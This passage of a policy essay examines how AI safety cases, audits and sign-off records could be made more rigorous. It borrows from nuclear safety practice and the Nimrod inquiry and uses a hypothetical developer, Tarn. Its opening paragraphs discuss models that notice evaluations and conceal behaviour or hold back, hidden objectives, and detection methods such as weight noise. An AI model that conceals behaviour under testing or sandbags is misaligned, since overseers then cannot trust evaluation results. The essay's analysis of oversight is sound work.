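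The evidence so far suggests that models don't always conceal their behaviour when they notice a test, and that concealment can sometimes be detected. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that noticing a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently in openly available models, although its detailed analysis of behaviour covered a single model. Mahran discusses earlier work in which researchers added random noise to models' weights to expose those that were holding back. But more capable models may be better at concealment, so a company cannot assume that last year's estimate still applies.

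Imperfect checks also limit what a company can credibly say. In March 2026, METR thought several claims in Anthropic's sabotage report were weak without more analysis and experiments. In its next review, in May, METR found another of the company's conclusions inadequately supported. Readers learned from these reviews which of Anthropic's arguments they should not rely on, though neither review proved that a model was safe or dangerous.

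Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models, or if the pilots showed that internal evidence worked no better than good behavioural tests.

### What older industries expect from a signature

Feakins and colleagues, whose complaint that AI safety cases focus on deployment came up earlier, think AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice behind it. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision that people have already made. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and the methods that have grown up around them would make a sign-off considerably more demanding:

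- **One continuous case.** A single safety case covers the system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues object even to a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect risks at another.
- **A hazard log.** The company lists everything that could cause harm and tracks what it has done about each item.
- **An order of work.** Engineers try to remove a hazard first. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, and record the risk that remains.
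- **A risk owner.** A named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.
- **A stated argument.** The case explains why each piece of evidence supports the claim it accompanies.

Heron's hazard log would have had an entry for help with making pathogens. The first control would have been to remove the dangerous research from the dataset. The entry would also have given both test scores and described the remaining risk, which the chief executive would have had to accept by name. When the engineer restored the research in the sixth week, the control would have failed and someone would have had to reopen the entry.

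The person signing would also make a narrower claim. Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of two University of York safety researchers that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. A statement such as "We have applied these controls to these hazards, and I accept what remains" is easier to check than "Heron is safe".

But these methods are hard to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which hazards a frontier developer should list, and that the field lacks the standards engineers elsewhere use to derive safety requirements. British regulators expect companies to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this rule could help with risks as extreme as human extinction, but it is hard to see how, because almost any expense would seem proportionate to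 preventing a harm that large. The Nimrod also came from an industry with decades of experience in safety engineering, so adopting that industry's methods doesn't guarantee that people will use them well.

### When auditing turns into paperwork

Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Demands for accountability lead organisations to make their work easier to audit, which can distort the work. Audits come to centre on internal control systems, so an auditor may check that an organisation has controls without finding out whether anything is safe.

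The White House Accord is open to this risk because three of its four layers check or oversee the company's own monitoring. All three could confirm that the monitoring works as designed even if it looks for the wrong behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues anticipate the problem. They want auditors to ask whether a company's staff actively look for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether its policies exist. Past failures suggest some signs that auditors have stopped doing this:

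| Sign | What happened elsewhere | What it might look like at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find missing papers but never wrong answers | A former inspector told a British rail crash inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" | The auditor confirms that the approval has five signatures and never opens the test results |
| People who know the system play no part | Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew its safety case existed | The testers never see the document that cites their score |
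| Obvious errors survive inspection | A butcher's hygiene plan claimed impossibly fast cooling, and inspectors missed it | The approval gives a number of operations that the chips could not have performed |
| Nobody returns to the file | Military safety cases sat on shelves | The dataset changes but the approval doesn't |

The butcher's plan, described in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, was discovered after an outbreak of food poisoning. A regulator could look for these signs before anyone is hurt, for example by asking the testers at Tarn to explain the safety case.

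Another sign would be a process that never stops or changes anything. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that its reviews have an effect. Its pauses in training are weaker evidence, since the main ones followed security incidents.

### What a record is worth after an accident

The Nimrod's safety case did not prevent the fire, but it helped investigators work out why nobody had. They found that BAE had left the fatal hazard open and, at meetings in 2004, had given the misleading impression that the work was complete. They also identified the wing commander who signed the case off without checking it carefully enough. If the sign-off had been an unrecorded conversation, the company and the wing commander could each have said that somebody else was responsible.

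A verified record would be even harder to dispute. If Heron caused a disaster, Tarn might claim that nobody could have foreseen it. An investigator could compare the committee's sealed file, which contained only the 12% score, with the testers' records, which also contained the 31% score. This would show that Tarn had the warning and that the committee hadn't received it, and the investigator could then ask the testers whom they had told. It would also protect committee members from blame for ignoring a result they never saw.

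The record has to include what people decided, what they knew and what they objected to. Tarn's original approval would have made the two objectors look responsible for a decision they had opposed.

People may also take more care if they expect an investigator to read the file, although that depends on there being an investigation. The investigation also has to be quick. The Nimrod inquiry reported three years after the crash, and in that time an AI company could approve several more models using the same faulty test.
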